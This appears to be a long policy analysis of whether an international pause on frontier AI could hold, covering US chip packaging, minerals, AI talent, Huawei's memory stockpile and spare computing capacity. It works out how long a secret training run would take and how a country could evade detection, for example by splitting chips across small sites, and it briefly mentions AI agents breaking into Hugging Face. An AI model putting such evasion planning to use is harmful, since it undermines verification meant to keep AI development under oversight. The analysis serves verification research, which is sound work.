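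Plans to package chips in the United States have advanced quickly in 2026. In June, Amkor, an American packaging company, signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand capacity in Arizona (Chen 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Nvidia has agreed to prepay $1.5 billion towards Amkor's planned plant there, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMKR Stock Soars 12% After-Hours*. Amkor said in 2025 that it expected to start production in early 2028. TSMC plans its own packaging plants in Arizona, but in January it was still applying for a permit to build one, according to SemiWiki.

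Intel's advanced packaging plant in New Mexico is a possible way around the delay. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that EMIB-T, Intel's method of joining dies, was gaining customers. Wei welcomed this because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Nvidia would have to redesign a chip's package to use EMIB-T, but that should be easier than moving the processor to another company's process.

The United States doesn't yet make HBM in volume either. Micron, an American company, makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Its new memory fab in Idaho should produce its first wafers in 2027, and Micron plans to add HBM packaging in the United States later. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana that should open in 2028, though the memory dies will still come from South Korea.

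If the United States lost only Taiwan, it could keep buying Korean memory, although TSMC makes the bottom layer of SK Hynix's newest HBM. If it lost South Korea too, the shortage would be much worse, and a lack of memory would limit American AI chips as it does Huawei's.

### How much longer and costlier an American fab is

Building and equipping a 2 nm fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2020 that a fab in the United States costs about 30 percent more over ten years than one in Taiwan, partly because Asian governments gave larger subsidies.

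TSMC's accounts suggest that it can afford the extra cost of its foreign fabs. The company expects them to reduce its gross margin, which is about 66 percent, by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. Taiwan News reported that the Arizona subsidiary's profit fell by 99 percent between the second and third quarters of 2025. By July 2026, the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits.

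Building fabs quickly is harder. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in April 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025), and expects to start moving equipment in 29 months later. If installation then takes as long as at the second fab, volume production will start more than three years after the groundbreaking. In Taiwan, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in October 2026 and expects volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later.

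This comparison may overstate Taiwan's speed, since TSMC could have prepared the site before the announcement. But Exyte, a company that builds fabs, gave a similar ratio in 2024, about 38 months in the United States to 19 in Taiwan.

Fab construction in the United States may be speeding up. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, says TSMC has cut the time to build a foreign fab from about six quarters to four or five. The third Arizona fab fits that claim only if the newspaper started counting well after the groundbreaking.

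### What public money has bought

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States. The Commerce Department made most of the large awards in 2024:

| Company | Award | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Processor fabs and packaging |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | Processor fabs in Arizona |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | Memory fabs in Idaho and New York |
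| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Processor fabs in Texas |
| SK Hynix | $0.5 billion | HBM packaging in Indiana |
| Amkor | $0.4 billion | Advanced packaging in Arizona |

Less than $1 billion of this $26 billion went to the two companies whose projects are solely for packaging, although part of Intel's award helped pay for its packaging plant in New Mexico. The government subsidised fabs more heavily than packaging, the step that now stops the United States from finishing its own AI chips.

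The tax credit for chip factories is probably worth more to TSMC than its grant. In 2025, Congress raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent of the investment. If nearly all the spending on a 2 nm fab qualified, the credit would be worth about $9 billion to $12 billion.

Trade policy has also added pressure. In January 2026, the United States agreed to limit tariffs on most Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in return for at least $250 billion of investment. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* attributes the whole sum to TSMC, but that can't be right, because TSMC had then pledged only $165 billion. The company pledged another $100 billion in July but gave no firm schedule, because the pace depends on demand.

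In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money was grants that Intel had already won but not received, so the deal paid for few new factories. It did help keep Intel in business. Intel is the only American company that can make leading-edge processors, so its survival would matter a lot if the United States lost access to TSMC's engineers.

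### Machines from the Netherlands

American fabs need ASML's EUV machines, as Taiwanese fabs do. But the United States is in a much stronger position than China, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego and other major parts in Connecticut. ASML got the light source technology by buying Cymer, an American company, in 2013. If the Netherlands stopped selling to the United States, Washington could block exports of those parts, and ASML would struggle to build EUV machines for anyone.

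The United States also has three of the world's largest makers of other chip equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. With those companies and the EUV light source, it already has much of what China is trying to develop. It lacks Zeiss's mirrors, the German lasers that drive the light source, and ASML's experience in assembling the complete machine.

The United States could probably build a complete EUV machine sooner than China, but the mirrors alone might take many years. American fabs could keep using their existing machines for a while, but like China's, those machines would need spare parts. The fabs also rely on Japan for most of their photoresist, which they can't store for long. An embargo by the Netherlands and Japan together could therefore hold the United States back for years, but it would also badly damage their own chip industries.

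### Minerals from China

China can't cut American fabs off from machines, but it dominates the supply of several raw materials they use. It made 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 percent of natural graphite and 36 percent of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. It was also the leading producer of germanium metal. The International Energy Agency puts China's share of rare-earth refining at about 91 percent.

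Gallium, germanium and rare earths matter less to the AI processor, which is mostly silicon, than to the equipment around it. Chipmakers use gallium in power supplies and radio chips. Germanium goes into optical fibre, which links the machines in a data centre. Rare-earth magnets move the stages that hold wafers in a lithography machine.

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of those two metals and antimony to the United States. It added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and extended them that October.

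The first restrictions caused sharp rises in the price of gallium and a rush to find other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. The later ban created shortages in the United States, and some companies got their metals through third countries, as Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reported. TSMC's first Arizona fab stayed in volume production throughout, so the ban didn't stop the United States from making advanced processors.

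Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in late October 2025, and China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. On 24 November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, even though the United States had just tightened its controls on AI chips. China's separate suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls expires on 10 January 2027, as does the wider trade truce.

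China has suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals but has not repealed it. In *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that exporters still need licences. China also still prohibits sales to American military users. Because the extension is short, Beijing could restore the full ban early in 2027 by letting the suspension lapse.

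Replacing Chinese supplies will take several years, but it looks much easier than replacing TSMC. Refiners outside China can recover gallium while making aluminium, and germanium while processing zinc. The South Korean company Korea Zinc plans to produce gallium, germanium and antimony at a smelter in Tennessee from 2029, with the US government as a part-owner. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so a few years' supply would be cheap to store.

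Rare earths are harder because refining them takes large plants and a lot of experience. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up with China within ten months. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) calls this too optimistic, which seems right given China's share of refining.

### Recovering from the loss of Taiwan

Replacing all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion, according to the best-known estimate, from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. That sum is between five and six times TSMC's capital budget for 2026. The estimate covers old and new manufacturing processes and the whole world's needs, so it doesn't directly show how soon American companies could get AI chips again.

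AI chips might recover faster, because they need relatively few wafers. If Taiwan's factories closed at the start of 2027, the Arizona fab could in principle supply processors for more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output. But packaging would limit output at first. TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging, mostly in Taiwan, so output in the first year might fall to around a tenth of its 2026 level.

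Packaging plants are much cheaper than fabs. TSMC spends only 10 to 20 percent of its capital budget on packaging, testing and mask-making combined, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion a year. With emergency funding, Amkor, Intel and others could perhaps replace most of the lost capacity by 2029. TSMC's second Arizona fab should be running by then. On these assumptions, production of AI chips for American companies could return to its 2026 level in about three years.

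That estimate assumes that South Korea keeps supplying memory, that Japan keeps supplying chemicals, and that enough of TSMC's Taiwanese engineers are available to finish the Arizona fabs. A war over Taiwan could make all three assumptions false. TSMC also does most of its research in Taiwan. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. If Intel or Samsung had to replace TSMC instead of adding to its output, five years or more seems more likely than three.

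Either way, by the time U.S. production recovered to its 2026 level, it would have been several times higher without the loss. TSMC's U.S. expansion should gradually reduce the damage. Hartware reports that about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and below could be in the United States by 2030. A five-year pause starting in 2027 would probably outlast most of the U.S. shortage, but China is unlikely to have its own commercial EUV machines by the end of it.

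## Whether a restricted power can train its own experts

China trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, and most of them now stay there to work. Engineers who can build and run advanced chipmaking machines are harder to replace, and China has recruited many of them from foreign companies.

The difference comes partly from tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by working beside someone who already has it. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None built a working laser from published descriptions alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already made one.

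AI research involves tacit knowledge too, such as how to tell early that a large training run is going wrong. But researchers publish many of their methods, and a student with a few chips can often test an idea within a day. Chip engineers have to practise on machines that can cost $250 million each, inside companies that guard their methods. They also learn from mistakes more slowly, because turning a wafer into finished chips takes months.

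### Who built DeepSeek's models

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a Hoover Institution study, traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. It used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to find past employers or universities for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. The other 90 had some foreign experience. Of those 90, 49 had an American affiliation, and 31 of these had spent just one year in the United States.

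The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026, after DeepSeek published two more papers. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (54 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

The true share may be higher, because OpenAlex can confuse people with the same name. The American institutions in the 2025 study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, where DeepSeek's staff are unlikely to have worked. The study also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, which doesn't fit the usual accounts of his career. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had a foreign degree.

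Some of the authors are not researchers. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model credits 30 people for labelling data and 17 for business and compliance work. The study is therefore better evidence about the company's whole staff than about its best scientists. Of the 31 people who worked on all five papers, 28 had known affiliations, and half of those 28 had spent time abroad. Foreign experience may have mattered more for this group, if OpenAlex matched their names correctly.

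### Where leading AI researchers study and work

The main counts of leading researchers all use NeurIPS, a large AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. Anyone who co-wrote an accepted paper counts as a leading researcher, and the country where they earned their first degree counts as their country of origin.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a count of authors from the 2019 conference. The Economist counted authors from the 2025 conference in the same way. The newest count, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers more of the 2025 conference.

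| Count | Sample | First degree in China / US | Works in China / US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 conference (Sheehan and Zhuang) | 675 authors of 175 random papers | 29% / 20% | 11% / 59% |
| 2025 conference (The Economist) | Almost 4,000 authors of 600 random papers | 50% / 12% | 37% / 32% |
| 2025 conference (Carnegie Endowment) | 10,280 authors | 57% / 13% | 41% / 34% |

In both counts for 2025, China has overtaken the United States, but the size of its lead differs. The Carnegie sample relies on authors who keep structured online profiles, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, so it may be less representative than The Economist's random sample.

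Both probably overstate China's strength at the frontier. More than 25,000 people wrote papers for the 2025 conference, and most of them have presumably never worked on a frontier model. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to be promoted, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little.

The next count may instead understate China's expertise. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that, after a dispute over who could take part, an influential Chinese science association decided to disregard papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists. If Chinese researchers stay away, China's share will fall even though its researchers are no less able.

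By these counts, the United States depends more on people from abroad than China does. According to Hindustan Times, 97 percent of the roughly 4,100 researchers working in China took their first degree there, compared with 34 percent of the 3,500 working in the United States. Without the researchers who took their first degree elsewhere, China would have about 4,000 and the United States about 1,200. So the sceptics' claim that a restricted superpower would train its own AI experts already describes China fairly well, but the United States less well.

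China should also have plenty of new researchers. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, where noncitizens earn nearly half of those doctorates. China's graduates still need practice on large training runs, though, and a country with few chips can provide little of it.

### Recruiting and training chip engineers

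In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts working abroad. According to Potkin, signing bonuses started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and recruits could also get help buying a home. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

Recently retired engineers were especially attractive recruits because they had the necessary knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints. Some worked under false names on the secret project that built China's EUV prototype. Potkin's sources said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without them.

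Even an experienced recruit can need years to rebuild the technology he knew at his old company. Lin Nan left ASML's research division in April 2021 after more than five years there, according to *Made-in-China EUV machine targets AI chip output by 2028* (Pao, 2025). His team in China reported its main result on EUV light over three and a half years later, in December 2024, and the team's light source was still less efficient than a commercial one.

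China may now have a complete EUV machine to study. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) doubt that having a machine would be enough to copy it, because it doesn't come with the tacit knowledge of the people who built it.

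The US government has tried to cut off that knowledge as well as the machines. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help Chinese fabs make advanced chips. The Wall Street Journal found at the time that at least 43 senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies were American citizens. American toolmakers also withdrew staff from Chinese fabs.

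But the rule doesn't cover Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean engineers who live outside the United States. Liang Mong-song, for example, was a senior researcher at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before joining SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017. The United States would also struggle to enforce the rule against people who have settled in China. Potkin reports that some recruits who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and kept both nationalities.

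Both superpowers expect to be short of chip workers:

- **China:** an industry report projected that the country would need about 765,000 by 2023, over 200,000 more than it had in 2020.
- **The United States:** the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics estimated in 2023 that it would be short of 67,000 by 2030.

These estimates deserve some caution, since the chip industry benefits when governments pay for training. They also combine technicians with engineers, so they don't measure the shortage of lithography specialists.

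TSMC's experience in Arizona gives a rough idea of how long training takes. The company sent American recruits to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months to learn from its engineers. In 2023, it still delayed production at its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. A new fab engineer therefore probably needs a year or two beside experienced colleagues. Learning to design a lithography machine should take much longer.

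Experts have to train newcomers in person, so the number a country starts with strongly affects how soon it can have enough. Suppose each expert can train two people at a time, and training takes three years. A country with 100 experts would have 300 after three years, 900 after six and 2,700 after nine. A country that started with 10 would be a little over six years behind. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that restrictions on experts work best before the first group arrives. China already has that group, as well as the graduates who are learning by taking machine parts apart and who earn bonuses for putting a part back together.

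Engineers also learn by working with foreign machines. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, Chinese engineers would lose some of their teachers but would have to learn to repair the machines themselves.

China's nuclear program suggests that a large country can recover from losing its foreign teachers. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, four years after the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear advisers.

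### Travel limits and visas

China has tried both to keep its AI experts at home and to attract others. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States because they might reveal secrets or American authorities might detain them. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that China can now also impose exit bans lasting months or years on citizens who break export controls in a way that threatens its industrial or technological security.

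China's Qiming Plan, a recruitment programme, offers returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, along with research grants and help with housing. In October 2025, China introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who don't need a job offer to apply. A state optics institute that works on EUV has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

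More Chinese researchers are returning to China. By 2025, 28 percent of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned, up from 12 percent in 2019, according to The Economist. But those with established careers in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still did, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. So China seems better at keeping new graduates than at winning back experienced researchers.

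The United States needs these people more than its visa policy suggests. About 35 percent of authors at American institutions in The Economist's analysis had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. Yet since 2020, the US government has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B skilled-worker visa applications for people living abroad. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' links to China.

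These measures haven't yet stopped the United States from gaining researchers overall. In the Carnegie count, 2,145 more people had moved there than had left, while China had a net loss of 1,729. But if the United States refused to join a pause and foreign researchers left in protest, or their governments called them home, it would lose a larger share of its experts than China would.

Travel limits could also make a pause harder to verify. If China held the passports of everyone who knew about a secret AI project, those people would find it much harder to leave and report it, as a defector reported the Soviet biological weapons programme.

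### Whether losing a few people would slow a country

Some defenders of a pause argue that so few people do frontier work that a country would slow down if it lost them, or even if they were just watched closely. DeepSeek's papers give this argument some support. Only 31 people worked on all of the first five papers, and the company named 18 people as core contributors to R1. DeepSeek would suffer badly if these people all left at once.

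But almost 200 others worked on those papers, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI train competitive models with their own teams. In the Hoover update, 80 DeepSeek authors had an American affiliation at some point. If all 80 left, DeepSeek would lose about 30 percent of the authors whose careers are known. These are its most cited researchers, so the loss would hurt, but the remaining researchers would still know how DeepSeek trains its models.

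China could also replace many of the people it lost. It had 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015, according to publication data in a TMTPost article by zhangxinyue (2025). Only a small fraction of them could lead a frontier project, but losing a few hundred experts would probably delay China by months or a year or two.

The argument is stronger for chipmaking. Only a few companies can teach someone to build an EUV machine, and a few dozen veterans may have saved China years of work. But the veterans China has already hired can teach others, so stopping the next recruit from leaving ASML would slow China less than stopping the first would have.

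Inspectors could interview a superpower's researchers if it signed a pause, but a superpower that refused to sign could hide them. On Huawei's chip projects, some staff sleep on site during the working week and have little access to their phones, and teams don't know what other teams are doing. Potkin still learned of the EUV prototype within a year of its completion. A secret AI project might stay hidden for longer because it wouldn't need thousands of engineers or a machine that fills a factory floor.

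### Whether AI can replace missing experts

AI systems can already write code and run experiments, so a country that lost researchers might need fewer replacements. A restricted country could keep using open-weight models even if foreign companies cut it off.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much skilled work AI agents can do. But hacking is unusually well suited to AI, because an agent quickly finds out whether a step worked. Testing an idea for a better model may take weeks of computing, and somebody has to decide which ideas are worth that time.

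The open letter from AI company employees about automated AI development is good evidence that insiders take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't measure how many researchers AI could replace. DeepSeek's growing list of authors doesn't suggest that the company needs fewer people, but this is weak evidence because a running total can't fall.

How much AI helps depends on which work it can't do. If it did three-quarters of every researcher's work instantly, a team of 50 could do what 200 people did before. That would make up for the loss of 150 ordinary researchers, but not for the loss of the only five people who knew how to do the remaining quarter.

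AI systems that do research also need chips, which a restricted country would be short of. In Gan's model, doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute. If AI did all the research, a country with 2 percent of its rival's compute would do research at about 14 percent of its rival's speed, however many graduates it had. China's large supply of researchers would then be worth much less, and its shortage of chips would matter more. If its rival had paused, though, a restricted country could eventually catch up even at this slow speed.

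AI has less to learn from in chipmaking, because companies keep their production data secret and much of the skill has never been written down. The Shenzhen laboratory may be unintentionally creating a record of that skill, because a camera at each desk films the graduates at work. A future AI system could perhaps learn from these recordings and teach new engineers, but the graduates in them had not yet built a machine that could make a chip when Potkin described their work.

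## Spare capacity and how fast a paused power could restart

A country with plenty of experts still needs chips and electricity to restart frontier development. Spare capacity is anything it could use for frontier training but currently uses for something else or leaves idle. It comes in four main forms:

| Form | Cost of holding it | Loss of value | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled chips and parts | High, because idle chips earn nothing | Fast while better chips keep appearing | Low once in storage |
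| Data centres that serve customers | Very low, because customers pay for them | Fast, but owners replace old chips anyway | Easy to find, but hard to tell what the chips are doing |
| Underused fabs and machines | Very high | Slow for machines, faster for skills and chemicals | High |
| Surplus electricity | Moderate | Slow, since power plants last for decades | High |

Stored chips become outdated quickly. By January 2026 the H100, which began shipping in 2022, brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If Huawei doubles the computing power of its chips in each of the next two generations, as it plans to, an Ascend 950 stored in 2026 will have a quarter of the computing power of a new chip by the end of 2028. But a stored chip still does as many calculations as before, so it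 is more useful to a country trying to surpass the most advanced AI from before a pause than to one competing with rivals that are still advancing.

Chips in a warehouse use no electricity, so satellites can't find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres through suppliers' records, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips. Inspectors could also check declared sites for hidden rooms. These methods would do little to find chips not yet installed, so finding those depends on sales records.

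China has also stockpiled chipmaking machines. According to SemiAnalysis, Japan and the Netherlands often match new American export controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. The memory maker CXMT did this in 2024 because it expected restrictions. These machines would help a restart only slowly, because chips take months to make.

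### Huawei's stock of foreign parts

Huawei has already used a large stockpile to get around restrictions. In 2024, it bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million dies bought from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip uses one of these dies, and the 910C uses two.

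China's chip companies also collected about 13 million stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between the announcement of US controls on 2 December 2024 and the 31 December deadline for full compliance. According to a think-tank report summarised by TrendForce, Huawei judged that it had enough HBM for a year's production.

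To estimate how long the memory lasted, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that one in five chips failed during packaging. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks, and each 910B needs four.

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stock at the end of 2024 | 13 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Needed for about 910,000 chips made in late 2024 and 2025 | 7.6 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

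The remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory replaced some of the stock that Huawei would otherwise have used in 2025. Foreign memory supported most of the roughly 800,000 chips Huawei made that year. In 2026, the stock should support 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes, or almost 40 percent of the year's output by computing power, and newly smuggled memory should support about 80,000 more. Epoch AI models the stock as fully spent by the end of 2026.

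Huawei built most of this stock within months, after the US government and the press had signalled the controls well in advance. Negotiations over a pause would probably give even more warning. A treaty could reduce the problem by counting chips and parts that each country bought before signing, though inspectors would need old sales records.

Huawei also used up its stock almost as fast as it could. China is short of AI chips, so storing them leaves Chinese companies with fewer to use. This makes it harder for China to hold "plenty of spare capacity", as the sceptics expect a superpower to do. A pause would make stockpiling easier, however, because developers would no longer need chips for frontier training.

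The stock also gave Huawei time to find a partial substitute. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Its HBM forecast still looks about right, but half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are 950PRs, which probably use that slower memory.

### How long a secret training run would take

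The time a country needs for a forbidden training run is:

time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose China secretly set aside a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, or 88,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about 150,000 chips, worth roughly $3 billion if each cost $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. Each H100-equivalent can do 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40 percent utilisation a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take:

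5 × 10^26 ÷ (88,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 14.2 million seconds, or about 164 days

A run of that size would use more than 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nobody knows whether that much compute would be enough to produce a dangerous system.

Utilisation might be much lower than 40 percent, given DeepSeek's trouble training on Ascend chips. Hiding the chips would probably lower it further. The reserve would need roughly 60 to 90 megawatts, or more if Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, and satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts. To stay below that size, China would have to split the chips between at least six to nine sites, and the chips would spend more time waiting for data from each other.

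Better training methods would shorten the run. The table again assumes that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year:

| Utilisation | Today's methods | After one year of progress | After two years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 164 days | 55 days | 18 days |
| 20% | 329 days | 110 days | 37 days |
| 10% | 658 days | 219 days | 73 days |

Two years of progress in methods would therefore more than make up for a drop in utilisation from 40 to 10 percent. That progress should be slower during a pause that also restricts research, but it probably wouldn't stop.

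The estimated length of the secret run also depends on the assumed speed of each chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. By the formula above, that would require them to run at their full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers. If the secret run could use less precise numbers throughout, it would take 82 days instead of 164.

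These figures cover only the final training run. A breakout would also need time to install the chips, test methods on smaller models and recover from failures. The formula gives the minimum time for this reserve, and a country with more chips available could move much faster.

### Data centres that could switch to training

Most pause proposals let companies keep serving existing models, and the chips that do this are by far the largest reserve for a restart. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns around 5 million, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Google's AI laboratory can't use a large part of this, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other work. A government could order a company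 to end those uses, though this would anger many customers.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. China had about 2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 of them, roughly a third. The smuggled total could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

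Two million is about a tenth of the world total, close to the 11 percent that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives when it measures compute by electricity use. A tenth is almost twice the share in *How to Catch a GPU*, which leaves out chips without a known owner. Huawei's 2026 output would add more than 40 percent to China's total, before counting any new foreign chips.

If China switched a quarter of its 2 million H100-equivalents to one training run at 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The five American companies could do the same in about four days with a quarter of their chips. Neither could easily reach these speeds, because the chips are spread across many sites and some lack the fast links that training needs. Even so, an open breakout with existing data centres would probably be much faster than a secret one with stockpiled chips.

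Diverting chips from customers would also be much easier to notice, since the customers would lose service and any inspectors on site would see the change. But the other country might still have only weeks to respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would therefore have inspectors first rule out chips that couldn't support a large training run, then check that nobody was using the rest for one. If engineers had already limited the links between groups of chips, a government would have to rewire its data centres before restarting, which would give its rival more time.

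China also has many idle or underused data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, the government is developing a marketplace for their surplus computing power, but has run into delays in sending data between sites and incompatible hardware and software. The same problems would make it hard to combine these data centres for a large training run, so they are probably a less useful reserve than the busy data centres of China's largest technology companies.

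### Electricity reserves

China has far more spare electricity than the United States:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spare generating capacity, compared with demand | 80–100% | About 15% on regional grids |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | About 445 GW in 11 months | 64 GW projected for the year |
| Price of electricity for data centres | About 3 cents per kWh | About 9 cents per kWh |
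| Connecting a new data centre | Rarely a problem | Can take years |

The figures for spare capacity come from David Fishman, an energy analyst quoted by Fortune (2025). If they count solar and wind farms at full output, they overstate the power available to a data centre at night or in calm weather. The South China Morning Post gives the figures for new capacity, and China Daily (2026), a state-run newspaper, says Chinese data centres pay about a third of the American price. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, a Bloomberg story from February 2026, reports the difference in connection times.

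Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres will need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). The AI chips Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 needed a little over 10 gigawatts in total. China could therefore power many times more AI chips than it has, and it will run short of chips long before it runs short of electricity.

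America's electricity shortage would matter less in a restart than it does in a race. Data centres that serve customers already have a grid connection, so they could switch to training without new power plants. The shortage would mainly slow the United States if it tried to add chips quickly after a pause. China could install new or stockpiled chips sooner, if it had them.

### What happens if factories keep making chips

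A pause on training would immediately create spare capacity. Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a laboratory working at full speed puts half of its compute into making its AI more capable. A pause would free that compute for other uses, but the laboratory could switch it back to training.

If factories keep working, the reserve then grows. Suppose China secretly sets aside a tenth of Huawei's output every year, starting with the 88,000 H100-equivalents above. The table shows how long the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take with today's methods:

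| Chip production | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first year | 164 days | 164 days | 164 days |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 164 days | 82 days | 55 days |
| Doubles every year | 164 days | 55 days | 23 days |

The response window shrinks in Gan's model because the follower's compute keeps growing. If it didn't grow, the paper's equations imply that the follower would need about 15 months to catch a paused leader, however long the pause had lasted. With growth, it needs 12 months at the start of the pause and less later.

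A cap on production could therefore make a long pause much safer. If factories could only replace chips that failed, neither country's total number of chips would grow. The factories would remain, but making new chips would take longer than using finished ones. After a restart, TSMC would need about three months to finish its first new chips, and SMIC would need about eight. Idle factories would also lose staff, and their photoresist would expire.

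The main drawback is that AI companies couldn't meet growing demand for the models they were still allowed to run. A cap at current levels would also preserve an American advantage of about seven to one in compute, so China would probably demand a higher limit. A weaker option is to let production continue and send every new chip to a monitored data centre. That would make it harder to build a secret stockpile, but with each year of the pause, a country that openly broke the agreement could restart faster.

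### What navies did after the treaties ended

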